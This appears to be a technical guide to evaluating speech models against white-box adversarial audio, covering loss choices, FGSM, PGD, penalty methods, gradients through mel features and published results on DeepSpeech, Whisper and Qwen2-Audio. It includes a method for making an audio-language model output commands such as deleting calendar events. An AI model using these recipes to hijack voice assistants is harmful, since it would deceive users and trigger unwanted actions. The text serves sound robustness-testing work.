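Five alignments reduce to "ab": aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab. The probability of an alignment is the product of its three entries, so a–b has probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224. The five probabilities sum to 0.629, and the CTC loss for "ab" is −ln(0.629), or 0.46. A targeted search lowers this loss for the phrase the tester wants, and an untargeted search raises it for the true transcript. Real recordings have far too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum of their probabilities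 efficiently.

The CTC loss suits training, but in an attack it wastes part of the perturbation on letters that are already correct. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the model already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but making the model more certain of the "A" also lowers the loss. Cross-entropy, the loss −ln(p) for a single choice, has the same problem. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) gives the size of its gradient with respect to the target's score as proportional to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability. The gradient shrinks as p grows but never reaches zero. If 40 frames already have the right letter at p = 0.9 and one frame has it at only 0.4, the gradients on the 40 correct frames add up to 4, compared with 0.6 on the frame that needs to change.

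The margin loss avoids this. For one frame it is

max(best rival score − target score, 0)

If the target letter scores 2.0 and the highest-scoring alternative scores 3.5, the loss is 1.5. Once the target is ahead, the loss and its gradient are zero, and the search can work on other frames or make the perturbation quieter. The formula printed in Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper reverses the two scores, which contradicts the explanation beside it. Minimising the printed version would have no effect while the target was behind and would reduce its lead once it was ahead. The paper's formula for silence has the same error, and should compare the highest letter score with the higher of the blank and space scores. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the image version of the margin loss with the correct sign.

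Unlike the CTC loss, the margin loss requires the tester to specify which letter belongs in which frame. Carlini and Wagner first found a working perturbation with the CTC loss, read off the most likely symbol in each frame, and kept that alignment fixed while they minimised the margin loss. They also gave each frame its own weight, because a single weight large enough for the hardest letter would be too large for the others. This lowered the perturbation's average relative peak level from −31 to −38 dB. The new recordings reliably produced the target transcript only with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. Beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts, often produced a transcript that was close to the target but not identical. A tester should therefore choose a loss that fits the decoder people will use.

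*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier paper by the same pair, compared seven losses on images. Cross-entropy, then the usual choice, did worst, giving perturbations about three times as large as the best loss did. The search minimised the perturbation's size plus a constant times the loss, and no constant suited cross-entropy throughout. Cross-entropy's gradient averaged about one millionth near the original image and one half near the closest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search was far too large later.

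Untargeted searches have a related problem at the start, when the model is often almost certain of the right answer. At p = 0.999999, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that answer's score has a size of one millionth, and at higher confidence it can round to zero. Testers can avoid this by instead maximizing the best rival's score minus the true answer's score. A later variant, the DLR loss in the AutoAttack collection of image attacks, divides this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The DLR loss therefore stays the same when every score is multiplied by 100, which doesn't change the model's decisions but can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero.

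### Losses for token-by-token recognisers

An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper has no alignments to add up. The usual loss is the average cross-entropy over the N tokens of the target, where the loss for token i is

ℓᵢ = −ln p(tokenᵢ | audio, earlier target tokens)

The condition on earlier tokens can make this loss misleading. Software normally computes each ℓᵢ as if the decoder had already written the earlier target tokens, so the later terms can be small even when the model would not write the first one. Olivier and Raj found that Whisper's first token was particularly hard to change, and that a standard targeted attack struggled as a result. They gave this token extra weight:

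L = [(1 + λ)ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N] / (N + λ)

With λ = 1, the value they used, the first token has twice the weight of each other token, so its share of the total weight in a ten-token target rises from 10% to 18%.

An average loss can also be low even when the decoder would get one token wrong. An average of 0.1 over ten tokens could mean that each has a probability of about 0.9, in which case a decoder that always takes the most likely token outputs the whole target. It could also mean that nine tokens are nearly certain and one has a probability of 0.37, so another token may be more likely in that position. The tester should therefore check for success by running the real decoder during the search, instead of relying on the loss.

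### Losses on internal representations

A loss can also measure how much a perturbation disturbs the network before the network produces any output. In SoundBreak, Hussain and colleagues compared six losses on VideoLLaMA2, which answers questions about a video using its picture and soundtrack. For each loss, they computed one ten-second perturbation in at most 150 passes over the training clips, and repeated it to cover longer soundtracks. They left the picture and the question unchanged. They then counted how many originally correct answers became wrong on 2,000 test questions. With unaltered soundtracks, the model answered 95.6% of the questions correctly.

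| Aim of the loss | Correct answers lost | SNR, ignoring volume changes |
|---|---|---|
| Make the right answer less probable | 10.3% | −11.5 dB |
| Make the audio encoder's vectors differ from the originals | 89.1% | −1.8 dB |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.2% | 0.3 dB |
| Reduce attention to the picture | 18.7% | −1.0 dB |
| Make attention random | 17.2% | 0.1 dB |
| Change the language model's hidden states | 15.1% | 0.6 dB |
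| All six, added with equal weight | 96.0% | −6.2 dB |

Attention here means the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to later computations. The encoder loss is the average cosine similarity between the vectors for the clean and altered sound, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It can be computed without a correct answer, and its gradient does not have to pass through the language model, which may be why it worked so much better than the loss on the output.

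The output loss reached 10.3% in a run of 300,000 steps, but with other training sets it reached 87.0% after 372,000 steps and 93.2% after 500,000. Hussain and colleagues also report that success depends on the random starting conditions. The table therefore shows which losses worked well under one schedule, but gives little idea of the best result each could achieve.

These perturbations were also not small. The limits ranged from 0.3 to 1.0 of full scale, and at 0 dB a perturbation has as much energy as the soundtrack. The study includes no random-noise baseline for these questions, although its weaker losses partly serve as one. The loss that reduces attention to the picture produced a perturbation nearly as loud as the encoder loss did but changed only 18.7% of answers, so loudness alone cannot explain the 89.1%.

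In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) compared two losses on speech recognisers, keeping the perturbation size equal. They perturbed 918 recordings of read speech separately, taking 300 gradient steps for each. One loss was the squared distance between the final layer's vectors for the clean and altered recordings, and the other was the CTC loss for the true transcript. At an SNR of 20 dB, the distance loss raised the WER of WavLM, a relative of wav2vec 2.0, by 47 percentage points, compared with 20 for the CTC loss. For wav2vec 2.0, the increases were 51 and 5 points.

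The CTC loss, though designed for transcripts, did less damage to them than the distance loss, plausibly because an untargeted CTC loss can keep rising without causing more errors. Reducing one letter's probability from 1 to 10⁻²⁰ adds about 46 to the loss but may spoil only one word, while reducing ten letters' probabilities from 1 to 0.1 adds only about 23 in total but could spoil ten words. The distance loss averages over every frame, so a perturbation that affects the whole recording can raise it more than one that affects only a few frames.

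Losses of this kind have zero gradient when there is no perturbation, because the distance is then at its minimum of zero and the cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1. The search therefore has to begin with a small random signal or, as in SoundBreak, another sound (a recording of bells). These losses also measure disturbance rather than failure, so the tester still has to check the output.

### Losses for denoisers

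A denoiser takes in noisy speech and returns a cleaned waveform rather than a transcript. The obvious loss is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the samples of the output and those of the clean speech. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make four denoisers produce unintelligible speech and found MSE unreliable for this, because their searches often achieved a large error just by making the model leave the noise in.

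MSE also depends heavily on timing. If a denoiser returned a 1,000-hertz tone half a millisecond late, a listener would hardly notice the delay, but every peak would line up with a trough in the original. The difference between the two signals would have twice the tone's amplitude, so the MSE would be four times the tone's average power. Deleting the tone altogether would give an MSE equal to that power.

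Schwarzer and colleagues instead used short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), a fixed formula that compares how sound strength rises and falls in each frequency band over short stretches of speech. A delay of half a millisecond hardly affects these patterns. The formula is differentiable, and lowering the score made the speech unintelligible to human listeners as well.

Raising the score was less successful at producing intelligible speech. In targeted tests, the team raised the output's STOI against a chosen recording while lowering it against the original speech. Some outputs scored above 0.5 against the chosen recording, yet a listener could hear at most a faint, robotic trace of it. So although a low score was good evidence that speech was unintelligible, a high score did not reliably show that anyone could understand it.

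Networks that predict listeners' ratings of speech quality made even worse losses. When such a network scores the denoiser's output, the gradient passes through both models, so the search can change the score by fooling the predictor rather than the denoiser. Schwarzer and colleagues saw this with two quality predictors and with Whisper's WER. The same measures were reasonably useful when the search did not optimise them, so a tester can optimise one score and check the result with the others.

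MSE is more useful when the tester wants a particular output, because an output with almost no squared error against the target has to sound like the target, whereas a waveform can differ greatly from the clean speech in many harmless ways. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* reports targeted attacks that minimised the squared difference between the spectrum of the denoiser's output and that of another recording. With no limit on the perturbation, the output had an average WER of 2% against the words of that recording.

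### Deciding what counts as success

Exact match suits a targeted claim because it leaves no room for interpretation, but it gives no credit for a near match. If the model gets five words of a six-word target right, the attempt fails, although the WER against the target is only 17%. The success criterion should also include the limit on perturbation size. Olivier and Raj say they counted targeted attacks only above an SNR of 30 dB, but the successful attacks on their two largest multilingual models average 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so they cannot have applied that limit to every success they counted.

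A WER under attack means little without the WER on the clean recording and under ordinary noise of the same strength. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested two kinds of ordinary noise, a second talker and the babble of a crowd. At an SNR of 20 dB, the second talker raised the WER by 10 points and the babble by 1, compared with 47 for the distance loss on WavLM. At 0 dB, the second talker raised it by 100 points and the distance loss by 94, so the adversarial result at that level is not evidence of a special weakness. Their Gaussian noise is a less useful baseline, because they limited its strength without scaling it up to the target level, and it has the same effect at 0 dB as at 10 dB. The paper also gives identical baseline figures for both recognisers at every level, which suggests that the figures may come from only one recogniser.

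Average WER increase and success rate can rank the same runs differently. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if it raised a recording's WER by at least 20 points to at least 30%. For WavLM, the distance loss at 20 dB and the CTC loss at 10 dB raised average WER by 47 and 46 points, but the CTC run had the higher success rate, 80% against 73%. Recordings with very many errors get extra weight in the average, whereas the threshold counts a transcript with 30% of its words wrong the same as one with no words right.

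In one of the targeted denoiser tests with limits on the perturbation, the average WER against the attacker's words was 20%, which suggests that most of the words came through. But the output scored only 1.81 against the attacker's recording on POLQA, a quality measure that runs from 1 to about 5, so it was not a convincing copy of the recording. The 20% average is also a poor guide to a typical case, because the standard deviation across the 100 pairs was 102 percentage points. For example, one output with a WER of 1,000% and 99 outputs at 10% would give almost the same average and standard deviation.

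Open-ended answers are harder to score. On a third SoundBreak dataset, VideoLLaMA2 described videos, and a language model judged whether each description was correct. An attack succeeded if this verdict changed from correct to incorrect. All seven losses had success rates between 41.5% and 59.5%, even those that had changed fewer than a fifth of the answers to the multiple-choice questions. These similar rates suggest that any loud disturbance would have changed some of the verdicts. A tester could check this by adding random noise to the sound of the same videos and scoring the new descriptions.

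## Running the gradient search

After choosing a loss, the tester needs a procedure for changing the samples. Most white-box tests of speech models use one of three. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Both use a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. A penalty method instead makes the perturbation quieter each time the attack succeeds.

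### One signed step

An untargeted FGSM search runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the recording x and compute the loss L for the true transcript y.
2. Backpropagate to the waveform to get the gradient g = ∇L(f(x), y).
3. Set δ = ε · sign(g), so that every sample moves by the full limit.
4. Clip x + δ to the range from −1 to 1, run the model on the result and count the errors.

A targeted search minimizes the loss between the output and the attacker's phrase, so step 3 becomes δ = −ε · sign(g). The sign is easy to get wrong. Żelasko and colleagues describe their step as lowering this loss, but their printed formula adds the signed gradient, which would raise it.

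There is little to tune because the step size is ε, the search starts from the original recording, and a restart would give the same answer. The main check is to compare the actual change in the loss with the predicted one, ε · (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). At a very small ε the two should agree, and if they don't, the gradient is probably wrong. If the loss flattens or reverses at a larger ε, the step has gone beyond the region where the gradient predicts the loss well.

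### Projected gradient descent

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes.

1. Start with δ = 0, or draw each sample of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Replace δ with δ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size. A targeted search subtracts instead.
4. Clip every sample of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and x + δ to the range from −1 to 1.
5. Record the loss, run the decoder and keep the most damaging perturbation so far.
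6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps, then restart from a new random δ if time allows.

For example, suppose an input has three samples, (0.20, −0.10, 0.05), and a linear model multiplies them by the weights (3, −2, 1) and adds up the products. The score is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.850, and the model answers "yes" above 0.80. The tester wants a "no", with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.004. The gradient of the score is the weights, so each step lowers the first and third samples and raises the second.

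| Step | δ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0.850 | yes |
| 1 | (−0.004, 0.004, −0.004) | 0.826 | yes |
| 2 | (−0.008, 0.008, −0.008) | 0.802 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.010, 0.010, −0.010) | 0.790 | no |

The third step would have taken each sample to 0.012, but clipping stops it at 0.010. Further steps change nothing.

A bad setting can make a model look robust. In the same example, five steps with α = 0.001 bring the score only to 0.820, and the answer is still "yes", although a perturbation within the limit would flip it. A random start can also add steps. From the worst corner, (0.010, −0.010, 0.010), the score begins at 0.910, and the search takes five steps of 0.004 to reach 0.790. Small steps and random starts help only when the gradient changes along the way. On a linear model it doesn't, and FGSM reaches 0.790 in one step.

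Steps can also be too large. Suppose the loss for one sample peaks at δ = 0.003. A signed step of 0.004 from zero overshoots to 0.004, the next one returns to zero, and the search alternates between the two indefinitely, because a signed step stays the same size even when the gradient becomes small. Shrinking the step solves this. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, cut it whenever the loss stalls, and Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues let it decay from 0.03ε to 0.01ε on a fixed schedule.

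When the limit is on the L2 norm, the usual update follows the gradient itself instead of its sign:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂, then δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

The second operation scales the whole perturbation down if it is too large. Samples with larger gradients now move further. In the example, an L2 limit of 0.0173, the norm of the final δ in the table, allows a score of 0.785 instead of 0.790 because the first sample can move by 0.0139. A target SNR of s decibels converts into an L2 limit of ε = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−s/20). *TransferBreaker* instead converts its SNR into a peak limit by multiplying the recording's RMS level by 10^(−27/20), or about 0.045. A perturbation whose samples all reach this limit in magnitude has an SNR of exactly 27 dB, and any other perturbation within the limit is quieter.

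#### How many steps are enough

The step count means little without the step size. Their product, divided by ε, is the distance, in units of ε, that a perturbation could travel if it never changed direction. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose their settings in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* by trying several combinations on held-out recordings.

| Study | Steps | Step size | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|
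| Żelasko and colleagues | 7 | ε/5 | 1.4ε |
| Liao and colleagues | 50 | ε/25 | 2ε |
| Prescott and colleagues | 100 | ε/40 | 2.5ε |
| Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues (L2) | 300 | 0.03ε falling to 0.01ε | about 3.4ε |
| Olivier and Raj (L2) | 200 | ε/10 | 20ε |

A sample that starts at one limit must move 2ε to reach the other, so a total travel of 2ε leaves no room for steps in the wrong direction. With seven steps of ε/5 from zero, a sample that moves the wrong way for the first two steps ends at 0.6ε at best.

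The seven-step search produced a strange result. At a peak limit of 0.01, Żelasko and colleagues measured these word error rates:

| Model | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| Encoder-decoder model | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| The same, trained without label smoothing | 22.2% | 58.6% |

Label smoothing trains a model to give the correct token a probability slightly below 1. The team wrote that the standard encoder-decoder model appeared more robust to PGD than to FGSM. But the FGSM perturbation, which produced a 65.3% error rate, lies within the same limit, so far more damaging perturbations existed than the ones PGD found. Both searches lowered the loss for a random target phrase, while the table counts errors against the true words, so PGD may have made more progress on its loss without causing more errors. Either way, PGD's 22.6% is a poor estimate of the worst-case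 error rate.

Fifty steps of PGD can also be too few. Liao and colleagues compared PGD on Whisper-small with a variant that uses momentum, keeping the perturbation limit (0.02), step size and number of steps the same. The variant keeps a running total of the gradients and changes each sample according to the sign of its total, so one contrary gradient doesn't reverse the direction in which a sample is changed. PGD raised the word error rate from 4.75% to 61.1% and the momentum variant raised it to 77.7%, so the PGD figure understates the error that perturbations within the limit can cause.

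When a tester compares models, the choice between a fixed step count and a fixed computing time affects which models look more robust. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked each speech denoiser for about the same GPU time, so slower models got fewer steps. They then repeated the test with 5,000 steps for every model and concluded that slower attacks did not explain why one model, FRCRN, had seemed more robust than two others.

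Restarts help when the search gets stuck on a minor peak of the loss. If a single run succeeds on a recording from 60% of random starts, three independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The tester keeps the result that is worst for the model on each recording. Prescott and colleagues used a random start but no restarts, so more runs could have raised their error rates but not lowered them.

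Plotting the loss after every step shows most of these problems:

| Loss in an untargeted search | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising at the last step | Too few steps, or steps too small | More steps |
| Zigzags with little net rise | Steps too large | Halve the step size |
| Flat from the first step | Zero or blocked gradient | Random start, another loss, a check of the gradient |
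| Ends at very different levels after restarts | Several separate peaks | More restarts, or momentum |
| Rises while the transcript stays the same | Loss unsuited to the failure | Another loss |

Ideally, the curve rises quickly and then levels off at about the same height from every start. This does not prove that the search worked, since all the runs could share the same fault.

### The penalty method

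The penalty method suits targeted searches, where the question is how quiet a perturbation can be and still produce the chosen phrase t. Carlini and Wagner write the problem as

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t) subject to peak of δ ≤ τ

where ℓ is the loss for the phrase, c sets its weight and τ is the current size limit.

1. Set τ high enough for success to be easy, and start with δ = 0.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the whole expression, usually with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each sample, and clip δ to τ.
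3. Run the decoder. If the transcript is exactly t, save δ and multiply τ by a factor below 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the steps run out or the search stops succeeding, and return the last saved δ.

Carlini and Wagner report that minimising the peak directly tends to oscillate without converging. The peak depends only on the loudest sample, so its gradient is zero for all the others. Lowering the loudest sample makes another one the loudest, so the search keeps switching between samples. The squared L2 norm penalises every sample at once, and the limit τ caps the peak. This combination is still in use. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) describes the attack as a transcription loss, a squared L2 term and a cap on the peak.

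If the weight c is too small, the perturbation shrinks towards zero and the phrase never appears. If c is too large, the phrase appears early but the perturbation barely gets quieter afterwards. Papers differ in which term c multiplies. Olivier and Raj multiply the size term by c instead of the loss, so a large c in their formula favours a quiet perturbation.

The schedule for lowering τ, the perturbation limit, restricts how precise the result can be. Olivier and Raj started at 0.1 of full scale and multiplied τ by 0.7 after each success, up to eight times. Each cut is 3.1 dB, for a total of about 25 dB. Żelasko and colleagues halved τ each time for DeepSpeech 2, which is a coarser step of 6 dB. They started at 0.01 for that model and at a much looser 0.75 for the encoder-decoder.

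A tester should plot the size of δ as well as the loss. In a healthy run, the loss jumps each time τ is cut and then comes back down. If the loss never comes down at the starting τ, that τ may be too small or the phrase too long. If the last success came just before the steps ran out, a longer run would probably find a quieter perturbation. Restarts are less common here, but the starting point still matters. Carlini and Wagner started their second attack, which used the margin loss, from the perturbation that their first attack had found.

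Steps can also be too large late in the search. Adam at first moves each sample by roughly the learning rate. Olivier and Raj used a rate of 0.01, but after eight cuts their limit is 0.0058, so a single step could move a sample across most of the permitted range. A smaller rate might have found quieter perturbations for the harder models.

### Passing the gradient through the features

All three procedures need a gradient for the samples, while most recognisers work on frequency features. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2018 that earlier work had found it difficult to optimise through this stage. The mathematics is ordinary, though. For one frame of N samples s₀, s₁, …, the forward computation is

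Xₖ = Σₙ sₙ · e^(−2πikn/N) (Fourier transform)

Pₖ = |Xₖ|² (energy at frequency k)

M_b = Σₖ F_bk · Pₖ (energy in mel band b)

z_b = ln M_b (the feature)

where F_bk is the fixed weight of frequency k in band b. The chain rule runs backwards through the same steps:

∂L/∂M_b = (∂L/∂z_b) / M_b

∂L/∂Pₖ = Σ_b F_bk · ∂L/∂M_b

∂L/∂sₙ = Σₖ (∂L/∂Pₖ) · 2 · Re(X̄ₖ · e^(−2πikn/N))

Here X̄ₖ is the complex conjugate of Xₖ, and Re takes the real part. In practice, software also tapers each frame at its edges, which only multiplies each term by a constant. With 400-sample frames that start every 160 samples, each sample belongs to two or three frames, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients from those frames.

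Dividing by M_b makes quiet bands sensitive. Adding one unit of energy to a band that contains 100 raises its logarithm by 0.01, while adding one unit to a band that contains 1 raises its logarithm by 0.69. This pushes the search toward putting energy into the gaps in the speech, where people also notice it most easily.

In digital silence M_b is zero, and software avoids taking the logarithm of zero by adding a small constant or by replacing low energies with a fixed floor. The gradient is zero with either method, because Xₖ is zero when a constant is added and a band below the floor passes back no gradient. Starting from a small random perturbation avoids this in many cases.

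The last formula also depends on X̄ₖ, which carries the exact timing of the original wave. The gradient for the waveform therefore depends on that timing, even though the features discard it. A perturbation that follows the gradient has to line up with the speech, sample by sample.

Many recognisers extract features with code that runs outside the library that computes gradients. The tester then has to rewrite that code in the library, and should check the new version by nudging a few samples up and down and comparing the change in the loss with the gradient.

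### DeepSpeech in 2018

Carlini and Wagner ran 1,000 searches, one for each of ten targets on 100 recordings, with up to 5,000 steps per search. Every search succeeded. The perturbation's peak level averaged −31 dB relative to the speech's, or about 3% of the speech's peak, with a 95% interval from −15 dB (18%) to −45 dB (0.6%). With the margin loss and greedy decoding, the average fell to −38 dB.

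Each extra character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Targets at DeepSpeech's maximum rate of 50 characters per second required perturbations of −18 dB. The method also worked on classical music without speech, although it took 20,000 steps and the perturbations averaged −20 dB. Generating one example took about an hour on a consumer graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti, but processing ten at once reduced this to a few minutes per example.

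FGSM failed at the same task. Carlini and Wagner compared the CTC loss along two straight lines from an original recording, one in the FGSM direction and one towards an adversarial example that the longer search had found. Close to the original, the loss fell faster in the FGSM direction, but it soon levelled off well above the value at which the model transcribed the target phrase. The loss along the other line kept falling. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the cepstral features and the many recurrent steps in DeepSpeech, which make the output highly nonlinear in the audio samples.

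FGSM could still cause untargeted errors, with more distortion than the longer search. This fits the two goals, since an untargeted step only has to change some of the letters, whereas a targeted one has to get every letter right, and the gradient at the original recording gives little information about how to correct the last few. Several steps may not be enough either. Żelasko and colleagues never got close to a target phrase with seven steps of PGD, and they expected that more steps would have helped.

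### Whisper in 2022

Whisper copes well with ordinary noise, and Olivier and Raj asked whether this carried over to adversarial perturbations. They tested all five sizes, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. Four of the sizes also had an English-only version. For untargeted attacks they used PGD with an L2 limit on 75 recordings of read English, and for targeted attacks the penalty method on 17, with up to 2,000 steps and extra weight on the first token. The table gives the multilingual versions and, for comparison, a conventional recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit. (The description of the method gives the lower SNR as 30 dB, but the results give it as 35.)

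| Model | Clean WER | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 40 dB | Targeted success | Average SNR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
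| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

On the largest model, white noise as strong as the speech caused about as many errors as a PGD perturbation at 40 dB, which has one ten-thousandth of the energy. Whisper small made far fewer errors under white noise than the similar-sized SpeechBrain model, but about as many under PGD. Training on a huge and varied collection of recordings had apparently made Whisper more robust to noise but not to this attack.

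Larger models made fewer errors under PGD, but every size got the same 200 steps, and the larger ones may have needed more. The targeted results are harder to rank. With 17 recordings, success rates of 52.9% and 82.4% correspond to nine and fourteen successes, and the fourteen on the largest model required louder perturbations. The English-only versions were easier to attack, with success on 76.5% to 100% of recordings at average SNRs of 39 to 41 dB. Those SNRs are close to the schedule's intended maximum of 45 dB, so the schedule may have kept some perturbations louder than necessary.

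On an A100, a data-centre GPU, an untargeted attack on Whisper medium took about 2 minutes for a typical recording, and a targeted attack took about 25 minutes. Simpler goals needed far fewer steps. The attack on Whisper's language detection took 30 steps, at 45 dB.

### Recognisers and audio-language models since 2025

Newer recognisers with published parameters still fail under white-box attack. *TransferBreaker* reports results for a strengthened form of PGD at 27 dB against four multilingual models, including Whisper-large-v3-turbo (a faster version of the largest Whisper) and MMS-1B (Meta's recogniser for more than a thousand languages). Each cell gives the word error rate before and after the attack.

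| Model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 13.4% → 128.0% | 16.9% → 158.6% | 37.2% → 158.4% |
| Whisper-medium | 15.3% → 118.1% | 22.2% → 147.9% | 38.4% → 164.2% |
| MMS-1B | 12.9% → 104.7% | 19.8% → 171.0% | 34.1% → 136.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 18.8% → 102.0% | 30.0% → 117.2% | 35.0% → 124.9% |

These figures do not show that models have become more fragile since 2022, because a perturbation at 27 dB has about four and a half times the amplitude of one at 40 dB, and the models make more mistakes in these languages to begin with. But they do cast doubt on the impression from other recent studies that CTC models such as wav2vec 2.0 are much harder to attack than Whisper. Prescott and colleagues' figures for random and adversarial noise show a wide gap on English. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM by at most 14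 points at 30 dB and 4 points at 40 dB, even with their better loss, whereas Whisper base reached 80.4% at 40 dB in 2022. Yet both CTC models in the table, MMS-1B and wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, have WERs above 100% at 27 dB. The difference could come from the language, the strength of the search or the 3 dB increase in perturbation level, and nobody has separated their effects.

Attacks on internal representations have produced the highest error rates on English. Zhang, Mi and their co-workers computed one perturbation for each recording that disturbed HuBERT, Whisper, a speech tokenizer and a set of cepstral features at once. They took 500 signed gradient steps with a peak limit and penalized audible energy. On one speaker's recordings, at an SNR of about 16 dB, HuBERT's WER rose from 2.7% to 156.9% and Whisper's from 2.1% to 111.4%. Gaussian noise at an SNR of 15 dB left both WERs below 4%.

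They also ran a control that few other studies include. They shifted the finished perturbations in time relative to the speech, which keeps their energy and frequencies the same. HuBERT's WER was 192.8% with the original perturbation, 13.9% with the shifted one, and 9.8% with Gaussian noise of equal energy. So nearly all the damage came from the alignment between the perturbation and the speech. At half the amplitude, the aligned perturbation still caused a WER of 59.1%.

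The search can perturb a speech model's features instead of the audio samples. Liao and colleagues add the perturbation to the features of a frozen speech model, then rebuild the waveform with a neural vocoder, a network that turns features into sound. The gradient runs back through the recogniser and the vocoder, and the size limit applies to the features. This raised Whisper-small's WER to 75.4% in 50 steps, about the same as the momentum attack on the waveform. The rebuilt sound differs from the original in ways that no peak limit or SNR controls, so the two results have no common measure of perturbation size.

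The time per step has not changed dramatically, because models have grown as hardware has become faster. Carlini and Wagner's attack took an hour for up to 5,000 steps, or about 0.7 seconds per step. Olivier and Raj's times for Whisper medium work out to between 0.6 and 0.75 seconds per step. Liao and colleagues took 10 seconds for 50 steps, or 0.2 seconds per step, on the smaller Whisper-small. One GPU is enough to test a few hundred recordings thoroughly, especially for untargeted goals. None of these 2026 studies of recognisers tried to make the newer models output a chosen sentence, so they don't show whether targeted attacks have become harder.

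Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model that takes in sound and answers in text. They used 5,000 steps of clipped gradient descent to make it output one of three target phrases, such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The attack succeeded in all ten trials for each of the 12 combinations of phrase, length (2 or 4 seconds) and peak limit (0.01 or 0.1). However, the model received only the noise, with no speech and no written prompt. This is easier than changing how the model interprets a real recording, because there are no spoken words to suppress.

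The search used the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the size of each step depended on the loss. The loss was perplexity, e raised to the average cross-entropy ℓ, so its gradient is e^ℓ times the gradient of ℓ. This multiplies the step by 148 at ℓ = 5 and by 1.1 at ℓ = 0.1, so the search moves quickly while the phrase is improbable and slows as the phrase becomes likely. A fixed learning rate can work well with this loss, but a tester who switches to ordinary cross-entropy would have to choose a new rate.

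Their untargeted results are much weaker. They computed noise on a batch of 100 clips, tested it on 2,000, and compared Qwen2-Audio's transcripts with the ones it gave for clean sound. The WER was 28% at a limit of 0.01 and 55% at 0.1. Random noise gave 21% at both limits, so most of that 21% probably has nothing to do with noise. The model puts "The transcript is:" before some answers but not others, and a comparison of transcripts counts the extra words as errors.

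## Setting a limit that matches human hearing

A peak limit allows the same change throughout a recording, but whether people hear that change depends on the other sounds present at that moment. Suppose a perturbation moves every sample up or down by 0.005 of full scale. During a vowel with an RMS level of 0.15, it is 30 dB quieter than the speech and hard to notice. In a pause where the room noise has an RMS level of 0.0005, the same perturbation is 20 dB louder than the room, and a listener clearly hears hiss. If speech fills four fifths of the recording, the SNR over the whole recording is about 29 dB, so checking only that figure would miss the hiss.

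How audible a perturbation is also depends on its frequency. Most of a vowel's energy lies below about 3,000 hertz, so the vowel does little to mask a hiss at 6,000 hertz. A gradient search on log-mel features tends to put energy at frequencies where the speech has little.

An MP3 encoder compresses audio by storing parts of the spectrum coarsely. This adds noise, so the encoder uses a model of hearing to work out how much noise each part can hide. Researchers who attack speech models have used the same idea to set a separate limit on the perturbation, called the masking threshold, at every moment and frequency.

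### What listeners can't hear

Sound levels in this field are in decibels relative to a pressure of 20 micropascals (dB SPL). On this scale, 0 dB is roughly the quietest 1,000-hertz tone that a young person with undamaged hearing can detect. The threshold in quiet varies with frequency. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use a standard approximation, given here with f in kilohertz:

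A(f) = 3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6 · (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴

The result is 23 dB at 100 hertz, 3 dB at 1,000, −5 dB at 3,300 and 5 dB at 8,000. So even in a silent room, a perturbation at 3,300 hertz is audible at a much lower level than one at 100 hertz.

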